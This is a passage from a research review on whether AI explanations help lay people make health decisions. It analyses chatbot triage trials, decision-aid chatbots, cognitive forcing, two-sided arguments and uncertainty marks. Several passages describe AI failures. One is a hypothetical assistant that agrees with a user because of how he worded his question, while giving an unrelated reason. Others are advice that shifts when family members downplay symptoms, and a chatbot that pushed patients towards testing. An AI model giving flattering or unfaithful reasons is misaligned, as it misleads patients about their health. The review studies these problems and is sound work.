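The heat maps in the skin study suit developers better than patients. A developer could use one to notice that a classifier was responding to a ruler in the picture. Lay people gained almost nothing from the maps. Compared with seeing the answer alone, their accuracy was about one point higher when the AI was right and about one point lower when it was wrong. They could see which part of the picture had influenced the AI's answer, but few would have known whether it should have.

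GPT-4V's reasons would be little help in repairing the classifier, because a different model wrote them. But lay people responded to them more than to any other explanation, which both helped and hurt their decisions.

An explanation can also help a patient decide even if it doesn't mention the model. Suppose an assistant compares seeing a doctor now with waiting a month, and gives the cost of an appointment and the risk of delay. If the facts are right, the man with the mole can use them to decide which he prefers. A developer reading the same comparison would not learn how the assistant would answer the next person, or whether an irrelevant detail in the photograph had affected its recommendation.

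Developers' tests may pass explanations that don't help patients and reject ones that do. But everyone benefits from knowing when a model is likely to be wrong. For example, the explanation "This system often mistakes moles for melanoma when there is a ruler in the picture" would help a developer fix the classifier and help a patient decide whether to believe it.

### Whether lay users need faithful explanations

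Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than whether people can check the answer. This view fits many of a patient's needs. Few patients would mind if a doctor recognized a melanoma at a glance and then explained the diagnosis with textbook criteria.

The objection is that unfaithful explanations can hide the error a user needs to see. Sun warns that they can give people unjustified confidence in a model's output and obscure the ways it fails. Suppose a classifier labels a mole as melanoma because there is a ruler in the photo, and another model explains the answer by describing the mole's border. The patient sees a sensible medical argument. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the ruler, which the patient could have recognized as irrelevant to cancer without medical training.

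Something similar could happen in an ordinary conversation. Suppose the man writes that his wife thinks the mole is nothing and asks whether she is right. The assistant agrees mainly because of how he worded the question, but it gives the mole's small size as the reason. If he measures the mole and finds that it is small, he will probably feel that he has checked the answer. If the explanation had mentioned the effect of his wording, he would have known that he had learned little more than his wife's opinion.

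Faithfulness can matter a great deal to a lay user when the real cause of an answer is something anyone could see is irrelevant. It matters less when the cause is a pattern in an image that only a specialist could interpret. The patient may then benefit more from developers using the faithful explanation to fix the model than from reading it himself.

The skin study does not directly support the objection. Heat maps were more faithful than GPT-4V's reasons, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw them did no better than people who saw only the answer. Heat maps are also harder to understand than prose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of faithfulness. To isolate it, researchers would have to show lay people the same wrong answers with equally readable reasons, only some of which revealed what caused the model's error.

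## Trials of chatbots in people's health decisions

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged answers that researchers had prepared. Someone with a real symptom has to decide what to tell an assistant, and can then ask it more questions. Trials in which people converse with a chatbot are closer to real use, but they test the assistant as a whole. If people decide better with a chatbot than without one, the cause could be its facts, its recommendation or its reasons. None of the trials below had a condition in which the chatbot gave answers without explanations, so they can't isolate the effect of explanations.

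### Ten medical scenarios

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, a US health policy organization, in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a health care provider.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied how people decide what level of care to seek, in a preregistered trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details,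 so participants had to work out which information mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, a model that searched the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person did up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind the choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

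| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

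The chatbots did not help. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups, though fewer than half of the control group's answers included one. The control and chatbot groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

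Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. People who had used a chatbot named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances of being right. This advantage doesn't apply to the choice of care, where everyone had to pick one option.

Bean and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. People using GPT-4o or Llama 3 were about as confident as the control group, and those using Command R+ were less confident. Compared with ordinary searching, then, the chatbots improved neither people's decisions nor their confidence. People were more confident when they had chosen the right level of care, which suggests they had some sense of when they were right.

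People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group but were more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. A company that judged its assistant by such recommendations would have been misled.

### Where the conversations went wrong

The table shows that the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of their conversations with people. The drop from the conversations to people's final answers was larger, because people often left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

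Participants had to choose among several suggestions. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants named at the end, 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. An explanation of which symptoms pointed to which condition might have made the choice easier, but Bean and colleagues did not compare different explanations.

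The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see why the models so often missed the condition. In 16 of them, the person left important information out of the opening message, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully say.

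The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong suggestions after the person supplied more details. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, though all the participants were in the UK.

In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The other person presumably didn't know that this mattered, and a doctor would have asked about it.

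Not everyone accepted what the chatbot told them. One participant seemed to hold back some symptoms to test its suggestions against them. Another, given a kidney stone scenario, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, and steered the conversation to the right answer. But a third justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Whether stronger models would do better

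Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) reports a test of 12 models on questions based on mistakes that models had made in medical conversations. GPT-4o got at most 15% right, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each got at least 39%. The questions were hard by design, so the difference between the models matters more than their scores. OpenAI has since released stronger models than any of these.

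A stronger model could clearly help people choose the right level of care, because the models in the trial got this right only 56% of the time even when they had all the facts. There is less room for improvement in naming conditions, which these older models could already do 95% of the time. Gains there would have to come from asking about missing symptoms and making clear which suggestion fits best. Newer models may well do both better, but a test that gives a model the whole scenario would not measure either skill.

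Bean and colleagues found that two cheaper kinds of test were poor substitutes for testing with people. The first used questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while people who used it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. In the second, GPT-4o played the patient and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' average scores on each scenario did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose, and only weakly predicted where they would choose the wrong care.

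This is a reason for caution about systems tested only on simulated conversations. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes an assistant that guides people using 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The assistant interpreted simulated patients' replies correctly 99.1% of the time. The idea is promising because a flowchart prompts the assistant to ask for the details that people in Bean's trial left out, but real patients may give vaguer replies than simulated ones.

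Newer products can also give bad advice. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The researchers made it answer in an exam format and did not let it ask questions, so it might do better in an ordinary conversation.

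According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the same study found that in borderline cases the advice was much more likely to change if the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Most changes were towards less urgent care. A man could get worse advice if he mentions that his wife thinks his mole is nothing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that researchers should test this first contact separately, including whether a model asks the key questions and corrects a patient's unsafe plans.

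A larger trial has compared DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, with a search engine. A copy of its registration on the website Syfrah lists it as completed, with a target of 6,360 participants, but gives no results. Participants choose a diagnosis and a level of care before they use the tool, then update both. Comparing their answers before and after should show how often a chatbot leads people to correct a mistake or abandon a right answer, which Bean's design could not show.

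### Chatbots before and after an appointment

Other trials have used the Decisional Conflict Scale, which measures how uncertain people feel about a choice.

Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomly assigned 125 US patients with incontinence, prolapse or other urinary symptoms to ask ChatGPT-4o about their main concern before their first appointment, to do so afterwards, or to receive usual care. Decisional conflict did not differ between the groups, either immediately or three months later. Satisfaction with the visit and patients' understanding of their diagnosis were also similar. The trial's abstract lists surveys of understanding but no test of factual knowledge, so it provides little evidence about what patients learned.

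The lack of effect has several possible explanations. Conflict was low in every group, so a chatbot had little room to reduce it. Each group had only about 40 patients, too few to detect a modest difference. The replies were also hard to read, with an average reading level of the last two years of high school.

People can learn from a decision aid even if their decisional conflict does not change. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* cites two trials in which ordinary decision aids improved women's knowledge without lowering their decisional conflict. A chatbot could have the same effect, but a trial would need a knowledge test to detect it.

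Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*. In their trial, one group of patients with worn hip or knee joints talked to a chatbot before seeing a surgeon. The chatbot gave them information about their condition, tailored to their goals. The preliminary analysis covers 51 patients, most of whom went on to have a joint replaced. Those who had used the chatbot reported less conflict about their decision on some parts of the scale. On the values subscale, for example, they scored 8.3 out of 100, compared with 22.6 for those who had not used it.

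A score of 22.6 is close to what someone would get by answering "agree" to all three statements on that subscale, and 8.3 is what they would get by answering "strongly agree" to two and "agree" to the third. So both groups felt clear about their values, and the chatbot group felt clearer. The evidence for even this difference is weak, because the researchers compared many scores and the significant results had p-values between 0.029 and 0.044, so one or more could easily be due to chance.

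Lum and colleagues conclude that the chatbot may improve how prepared patients are. But they did not test patients' knowledge, and they measured anxiety without reporting the results. The patients may have understood surgery better, or a friendly conversation may have reassured them without teaching them much. Reviewers rated every reply as harmless. This makes it less likely that the chatbot misled anyone, but it does not show that patients took in what they were told.

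Trials like these need a comparison group because decisional conflict tends to fall anyway once people have talked to a professional. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' average conflict fell from about 57 to 10 after ordinary counselling and from 43 to 9 when they also had a decision aid. The aid had no additional effect on conflict, but if the researchers had studied only patients who had it, they might have credited it with the 34-point fall.

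*Effectiveness of an Interactive Consulting System to Enhance Patients' Decision-making* (2023) is the registration of a trial comparing a chatbot based on a language model with a traditional decision aid booklet for cataract patients. Both groups get explanatory material, so the trial should be a better test of whether being able to ask questions helps. The registration gives the trial's aim but no results.

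### Assistants built on a decision guide

Some developers have combined a chatbot with the methods of decision aids. The Ottawa Personal Decision Guide is a worksheet that takes people through what they know about a decision, what matters to them and what support they need. *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid Following the Ottawa Decision Guide* (Liu, An and Mihalcea, 2025) describes an assistant based on this worksheet for men with early prostate cancer. The assistant interviews the patient, shows him relevant information from a cancer guidebook and asks which factors matter most to him. It then writes a summary that he can edit and suggests questions for his doctor.

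Ten men tried the assistant and gave its information an average of 6.7 out of 7 for relevance. The researchers did not test what the men had learned or whether they were better able to make a decision. One man had advanced cancer and joined the study by mistake, so the assistant gave him information that did not fit his illness. Judging by the average and spread of the ratings, nobody scored the information below 6, so if this man was among the ten, he must also have rated it highly relevant.

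Lay people's ratings were also a poor guide to quality in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026). Five physicians found clear differences in quality between ChatGPT's, Gemini's and Claude's replies to patients' questions, but ten lay people rated all three favourably and similarly. With ChatGPT, lay people tended to find replies harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is plausible because complete answers are often complicated.

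Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026) measured both knowledge and feelings in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*. Their chatbot, Alex, helps cancer patients decide whether to have a test for inherited mutations that raise cancer risk. It uses GPT-4 but draws its answers from material that experts have checked. In a pilot trial, 15 patients had access to Alex, and 13 got only a letter saying they were eligible for the test and recommending genetic counselling.

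| After the trial began | Alex | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 10 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Decisional conflict, out of 100 | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| Decisional regret, out of 100 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Had the test | 11 of 15 | 1 of 13 |

People with Alex felt much less conflicted than the other group but knew no more, and both groups got most of the knowledge quiz wrong. These scores don't support Tundealao and colleagues' conclusion that Alex helped people make informed choices. Without the quiz, the other results would have looked like strong evidence for that conclusion.

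The researchers suggest that the groups had similar scores because people looked up the answers after the first survey. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since people who had done so should have scored more than four out of ten. With only 28 patients, the trial could also have missed a real gain in knowledge.

The researchers acknowledge several possible causes of the low conflict besides Alex's explanations. By the final survey, the 11 patients tested had their results, and none had a mutation known to be harmful, which probably reassured them. In the other group, nearly everyone was untested, and some may still have been deciding. People who haven't decided will score higher on the conflict scale.

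Alex also made testing easier by letting patients request a kit in the chat and receive it by post. It also favoured testing. Some early users found it pushy, so the researchers added an option to take more time. But they also replaced questions about whether people wanted testing with a statement that it was "highly recommended". That wording is defensible, because national guidelines do recommend the test for these patients. Still, it makes Alex unlike a conventional decision aid, and the high uptake doesn't show that people weighed up the options for themselves.

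### Teaching people how to use a chatbot

If people get poor advice because they leave out important details, they might do better with some practice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone consulted the chatbot P&P Care, which used GPT-4o mini. Its developers designed it to ask about symptoms and medical history, then suggest up to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. Half the participants first had access to videos of 30 seconds or less on topics such as how to start a conversation.

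Raters who did not know which group each person was in read the conversations and scored how aware the person was of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without them. People's ratings of their own awareness were almost the same in both groups (3.79 and 3.72), and the small difference could be due to chance. People overrated themselves less with the videos, but only because their actual awareness was higher.

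The raters scored signs of understanding in the conversations, which is less direct than testing knowledge. People who had access to the videos also had longer conversations, so the raters had more chances to find those signs. Since everyone used the chatbot, the trial shows the value of the lessons, not of the chatbot or its explanations. Even so, it suggests that teaching users could reduce some of the problems seen in the conversations in Bean's study.

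The results of these trials can be compared by what people knew and how they felt.

| Trial | What people knew | How they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, chatbot or usual sources | Named fewer relevant conditions with a chatbot | No more confident with a chatbot |
| Wood and colleagues, chatbot or usual care | No factual test reported | No difference in conflict |
| Lum and colleagues, chatbot or usual care | Not tested | Less conflict on some measures |
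| Tundealao and colleagues, chatbot or letter | No clear difference | Less conflict and regret |
| Li and colleagues, chatbot with or without lessons | More aware of their needs with lessons | No clear difference in self-rated awareness |

None of these trials found that chatbots both increased people's knowledge and made them feel better informed or less conflicted. Ordinary decision aids have done both on average, though in far more trials and with carefully checked texts. The chatbot trials are too few and too different to show that chatbots can't do the same.

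### Patients who use assistants for weeks

Each of these trials tested a chatbot at one point, but an illness usually involves a series of decisions. The man with the mole might ask an assistant whether to see a doctor, then what the doctor meant by "atypical", and later whether a scar should still be red. Cao and colleagues followed this kind of use in their four-week diary study and interviewed the patients afterwards.

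The patients used assistants to question or negotiate treatment decisions with their clinicians, and for comfort and company while they were ill. Their relationships with clinicians also changed, because they came to appointments with more information and sometimes trusted the clinician's authority less. A questionnaire after a single conversation would miss most of this. The findings also suggest that patients may value an explanation because it makes an appointment less frightening, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure.

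Cao and colleagues conclude that assistants empower patients. The diaries are good evidence that patients felt this way, but without a comparison group they can't show that patients made better decisions than they would have made without an assistant. A patient who challenges a doctor because of an assistant's explanation may be catching a mistake or resisting good advice, and one could feel just as empowering as the other. People who agree to keep a diary about their use of AI may also be more enthusiastic about it than most. The researchers had told them at the start that assistants do not replace medical care, a warning that many users ignore or never get.

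Wood's trial did have a comparison group and followed up with patients after three months. By then, patients asked to use ChatGPT around their appointment were more likely than the others to be using a chatbot at home, even though ChatGPT had not reduced their decisional conflict or made them more satisfied with their visit.

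## Changes to explanations that have been tested

An AI's explanation usually gives reasons to accept its answer, and lay users often know too little to think of objections themselves. Researchers have therefore tried changing what the explanation contains, when people see it, and whether it comes with a recommendation. Several of these changes resemble features of patient decision aids.

### Arguments for and against the answer

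The nearest equivalent to a decision aid's benefits and harms is a case for the AI's answer followed by a case against it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested four kinds of explanation using hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates because they wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but too little to solve the problem. Each person saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw, respectively, supporting reasons, reasons on both sides, the model's full reasoning trace (the working text it produced before answering) and a summary of the trace.

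| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Supporting reasons | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.4% | 41.9% |

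False trust, the paper's own measure, is the share of the answers people judged correct that were actually wrong, whereas over-reliance concerns the share of wrong answers that people accept. False trust depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, false trust with reasons on both sides would have been under 4%, even though people would have been no better at spotting errors.

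In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and they did as well with the full trace as with both sides. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped. The paper's table also shows less false trust with traces and supporting reasons than with the answer alone, although the text states the opposite. People shown both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers.

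Each group made about 200 judgments, so the group shown both sides differed from the group shown only the answer by about 13 judgments, and from the group shown supporting reasons by about four. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Compared with supporting reasons, the two-sided version lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points, but it also lowered acceptance of right answers by 6.3 points. By the accuracy formula given earlier, people would do better with both sides only if the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, about 67% of their judgments would be correct with both sides and 72% with supporting reasons.

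Weak objections may be part of the problem. In the paper's sample problem, the AI's answer was right, and the case against it mostly listed mistakes that someone might make, such as an integration error. Such warnings apply to almost any calculation, so they give the reader no reason to doubt this one in particular.

Other experiments have found a similar trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, explanations for both sides made people checking claims more accurate than a one-sided explanation did when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. People did not do significantly better with both sides than with passages retrieved by a search. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model's guess was wrong, though only in an exploratory analysis.

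In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other. One defended a true statement about an obscure scientific or technological development, and the other defended a false one. Non-experts picked the statement they believed, read the debate and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, which was equally likely to be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

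This is the best evidence that hearing both sides can correct a mistaken belief. But the debate group's accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and it ended not far above 50%. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

### Evidence without a recommendation

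Someone who reads arguments for and against an AI's answer still knows what the AI recommends. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes leaving the recommendation out. In this approach, called evaluative AI, the system may rule out unlikely options, but the user chooses which remaining options to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each. The man with the mole might ask what in his photograph suggests melanoma, then what suggests a harmless mole, and draw his own conclusion.

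Another approach is to show people evidence about the possibilities without recommending one, in the hope that they will rely on the evidence. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments comparing this approach with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People made more accurate decisions and over-relied less than with recommendations, but they relied on the AI slightly too little when it was right. These results are encouraging, and the design is closer to a decision aid than any other discussed here. It also requires the most from users, who must know which possibilities are worth exploring and how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

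### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. People either made their own decision before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The task was to look at a photograph of a meal and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and every suggestion came with an explanation.

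| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points but hardly changed overall accuracy, so people must have been less accurate when the AI was right. Based on a rough calculation from the table, their accuracy in those cases was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. When the AI was wrong, people did far better with no AI than with any version of it.

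The benefit is not reliable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. In the skin study, deciding first made little difference to final accuracy.

People who commit to an answer may also defend it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players answered questions, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team rejected the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Every team answered before seeing the suggestions, so the study can't show whether answering first caused these rejections. Explanations did help a little, as teams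 were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues in the question.

A milder option is to show the evidence before the AI's conclusion. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people customer reviews of products such as a camera and a dog leash, along with AI summaries of reviews. The summaries influenced opinions more when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Opinions of the products could not be scored as right or wrong, so the experiment measured influence rather than the quality of decisions. But it suggests that an assistant could reduce the influence of its conclusion by showing its sources first.

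A system can also ask questions about its answer instead of delaying it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI for writing tasks and reviewed its plan before its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, and combining the two was no better than asking about assumptions alone. These were office tasks, but an assistant could similarly ask the man with the mole whether it was right to assume that the mole had changed only recently.

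### Marking the uncertain parts

An assistant could also show users where to look for errors. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates, and a program can highlight the pieces with low probabilities.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 120 people to work out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using an AI search tool. For one group, the tool marked figures in red if the model gave them a probability of 50% or less. For another, it also marked the more probable figures in green. On two easy comparisons, all groups did well. On a third, where the tool's first reply was often wrong, 26% of people chose the right car without marks, 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours.

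People who saw red marks often searched again, which took extra time but usually led them to the right figures. The researchers had set up the task so that searching again would help. The wrong figures had low probabilities, and the tool had access to the correct ones for every search after the first. A model can also give a wrong figure a high probability, in which case green marks would make decisions worse.

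*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested similar marks under less favourable conditions and compared them with two other changes. The 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. One group saw ordinary advice with reasons. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw reasons that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT questions on which the participant and GPT-4o at first disagreed.

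| | Ordinary advice | With disclaimer | With highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Discernment | 10 points | 27 points | 14 points | 21 points |

All three changes led people to reject more wrong advice, but with highlighting or a missing answer they also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two. This usefully adds to Zhou and colleagues' work on warning cards, which found that the cards lowered trust but did not show what happened to reliance. The result is fragile, though, because it rests on two questions, and no change improved the balance on the bean jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears under every reply.

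Highlighting probably worked better for the cars because people could act on it, for example by looking up a cargo space figure marked in red. A word marked in pink in an argument about logic may only mean that the model could have phrased it differently, and Bo and colleagues had asked people not to consult other sources.

The results on confidence are less encouraging. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after wrongly following or wrongly rejecting the advice than after making the right choice. The disclaimer was the only version where people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice.

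Stating a probability for each possible answer is simpler than marking words. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, stating probabilities did not clearly improve accuracy, although students solving visual puzzles rated them as clearer than written reasons or heat maps.

### Eight styles of advice

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared styles of advice on a single task, judging whether claims were true. The 98 participants gave a first answer and could then ask for help. The advice could be a direct statement of the key fact, step-by-step reasoning or a series of Socratic questions. In other styles, it left out the crucial detail, digressed into related facts or included deliberate absurdities.

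On average, accuracy rose from 56% before the advice to 72% after it. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 22 points, and plain statements of fact also did well. Socratic questions did not improve accuracy, and people took 18 seconds longer with them than with the plain facts. Even absurd advice raised accuracy by 18 points, perhaps because the nonsense made readers more careful and the advice still contained the facts they needed.

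Participants most liked the style that gave loosely related facts, and found it quick and simple. It raised accuracy by 10 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. Confidence rose with all eight styles, including the Socratic questions.

The comparison between styles is only suggestive. Each style had its own five claims, and some sets may have been easier than others. The researchers also wrote the advice by hand from correct evidence, whereas an assistant may reason step by step from a false premise.

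### Keeping the two judgments apart

If people are bad at deciding when to accept an AI's advice, one solution is to remove that decision. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers used their ten datasets to calculate how this method would have performed for every possible pair of people. On average, it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved the fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

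The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI is wrong, the method does about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because independent people often make the same mistake as the AI. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

A clinic could adopt this method more easily than a person at home. The man with the mole could write down his own view before asking an assistant, and show the mole to someone else if he and the assistant disagreed. In practice, he would need a nurse or a doctor for this, because a friend who knows nothing about moles would be little help in settling the disagreement.

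Cohen and colleagues tried a rule that needs no second person. It accepts the AI's answer when the model gives it a much higher probability than the next best answer, and otherwise keeps the person's own. They applied the rule to the visual puzzles afterwards and found that it would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. It has not yet been tested on new data. Like Berger's method, it makes explanations unnecessary.

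### Whether people will put up with it

Many of these changes slow users down or withhold what they asked for. Users may get annoyed and switch to an assistant that simply answers, and the safeguards would then not protect them.

There is good evidence that these changes can annoy people. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* describes the user experience with forcing designs as significantly worse. Bo and colleagues found that people considered the advice less helpful with each of their three changes, and that leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on advice about the jars. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people said 83% of the time that supporting reasons had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% for reasons on both sides. However, a separate model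 had written the supporting reasons afterward, so they could not have shown how the AI reached its answer.

The evidence that people would stop using the assistant is much weaker. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but they were not significantly less keen to use it often. Average ratings of the search tool were slightly lower with red and green marks, but not significantly so. All these ratings came from single sessions with paid participants, who had no rival product to switch to. A company could settle the question by giving some of its users a modified assistant and counting how many came back.

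Users' ratings are also a poor way to choose between designs. Ghosh's participants preferred the less effective question, and Sabouri's preferred a style with no reliable benefit. In Buçinca's experiment, the people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that tuned its explanations to please users could easily remove the features that protect them.

The objection is strongest when the assistant is nearly always right, since friction then slows people down and leads them to reject good answers for little benefit. That is a reason to prefer measures that appear only when needed, such as a red mark on a doubtful figure, over those that delay every answer, such as a 30-second wait.

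### How the changes compare with decision aids

| Feature of a decision aid | Closest change to an AI explanation | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and harms of each option | Arguments for and against, debate | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but sometimes fewer right ones too |
| Chance of each outcome | Marks on uncertain figures, probabilities for answers | Helped when people could check again, otherwise little clear benefit |
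| No recommendation | Evidence for each option, reasons without the answer | Less over-reliance, with some right answers lost |
| Exercises on personal values | None in these experiments | Unknown |

The matches are only approximate, because a decision aid states the chance that something will happen to the patient, such as a stroke, while the marks and probabilities in these experiments concern the chance that the AI is wrong. The man with the mole needs to know both, because a 3% risk of melanoma means little if it comes from an assistant that is often mistaken.

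When a question has a right answer, one side of a two-sided explanation must support a wrong answer, and a fluent model can make that side sound better than it deserves. When a decision depends on personal preference, such as whether to have a harmless mole removed, both sides can be entirely true. The mole may catch on a collar, and removing it would leave a scar. Two-sided explanations may therefore suit such decisions better than the exam problems and factual claims on which researchers have mostly tested them.

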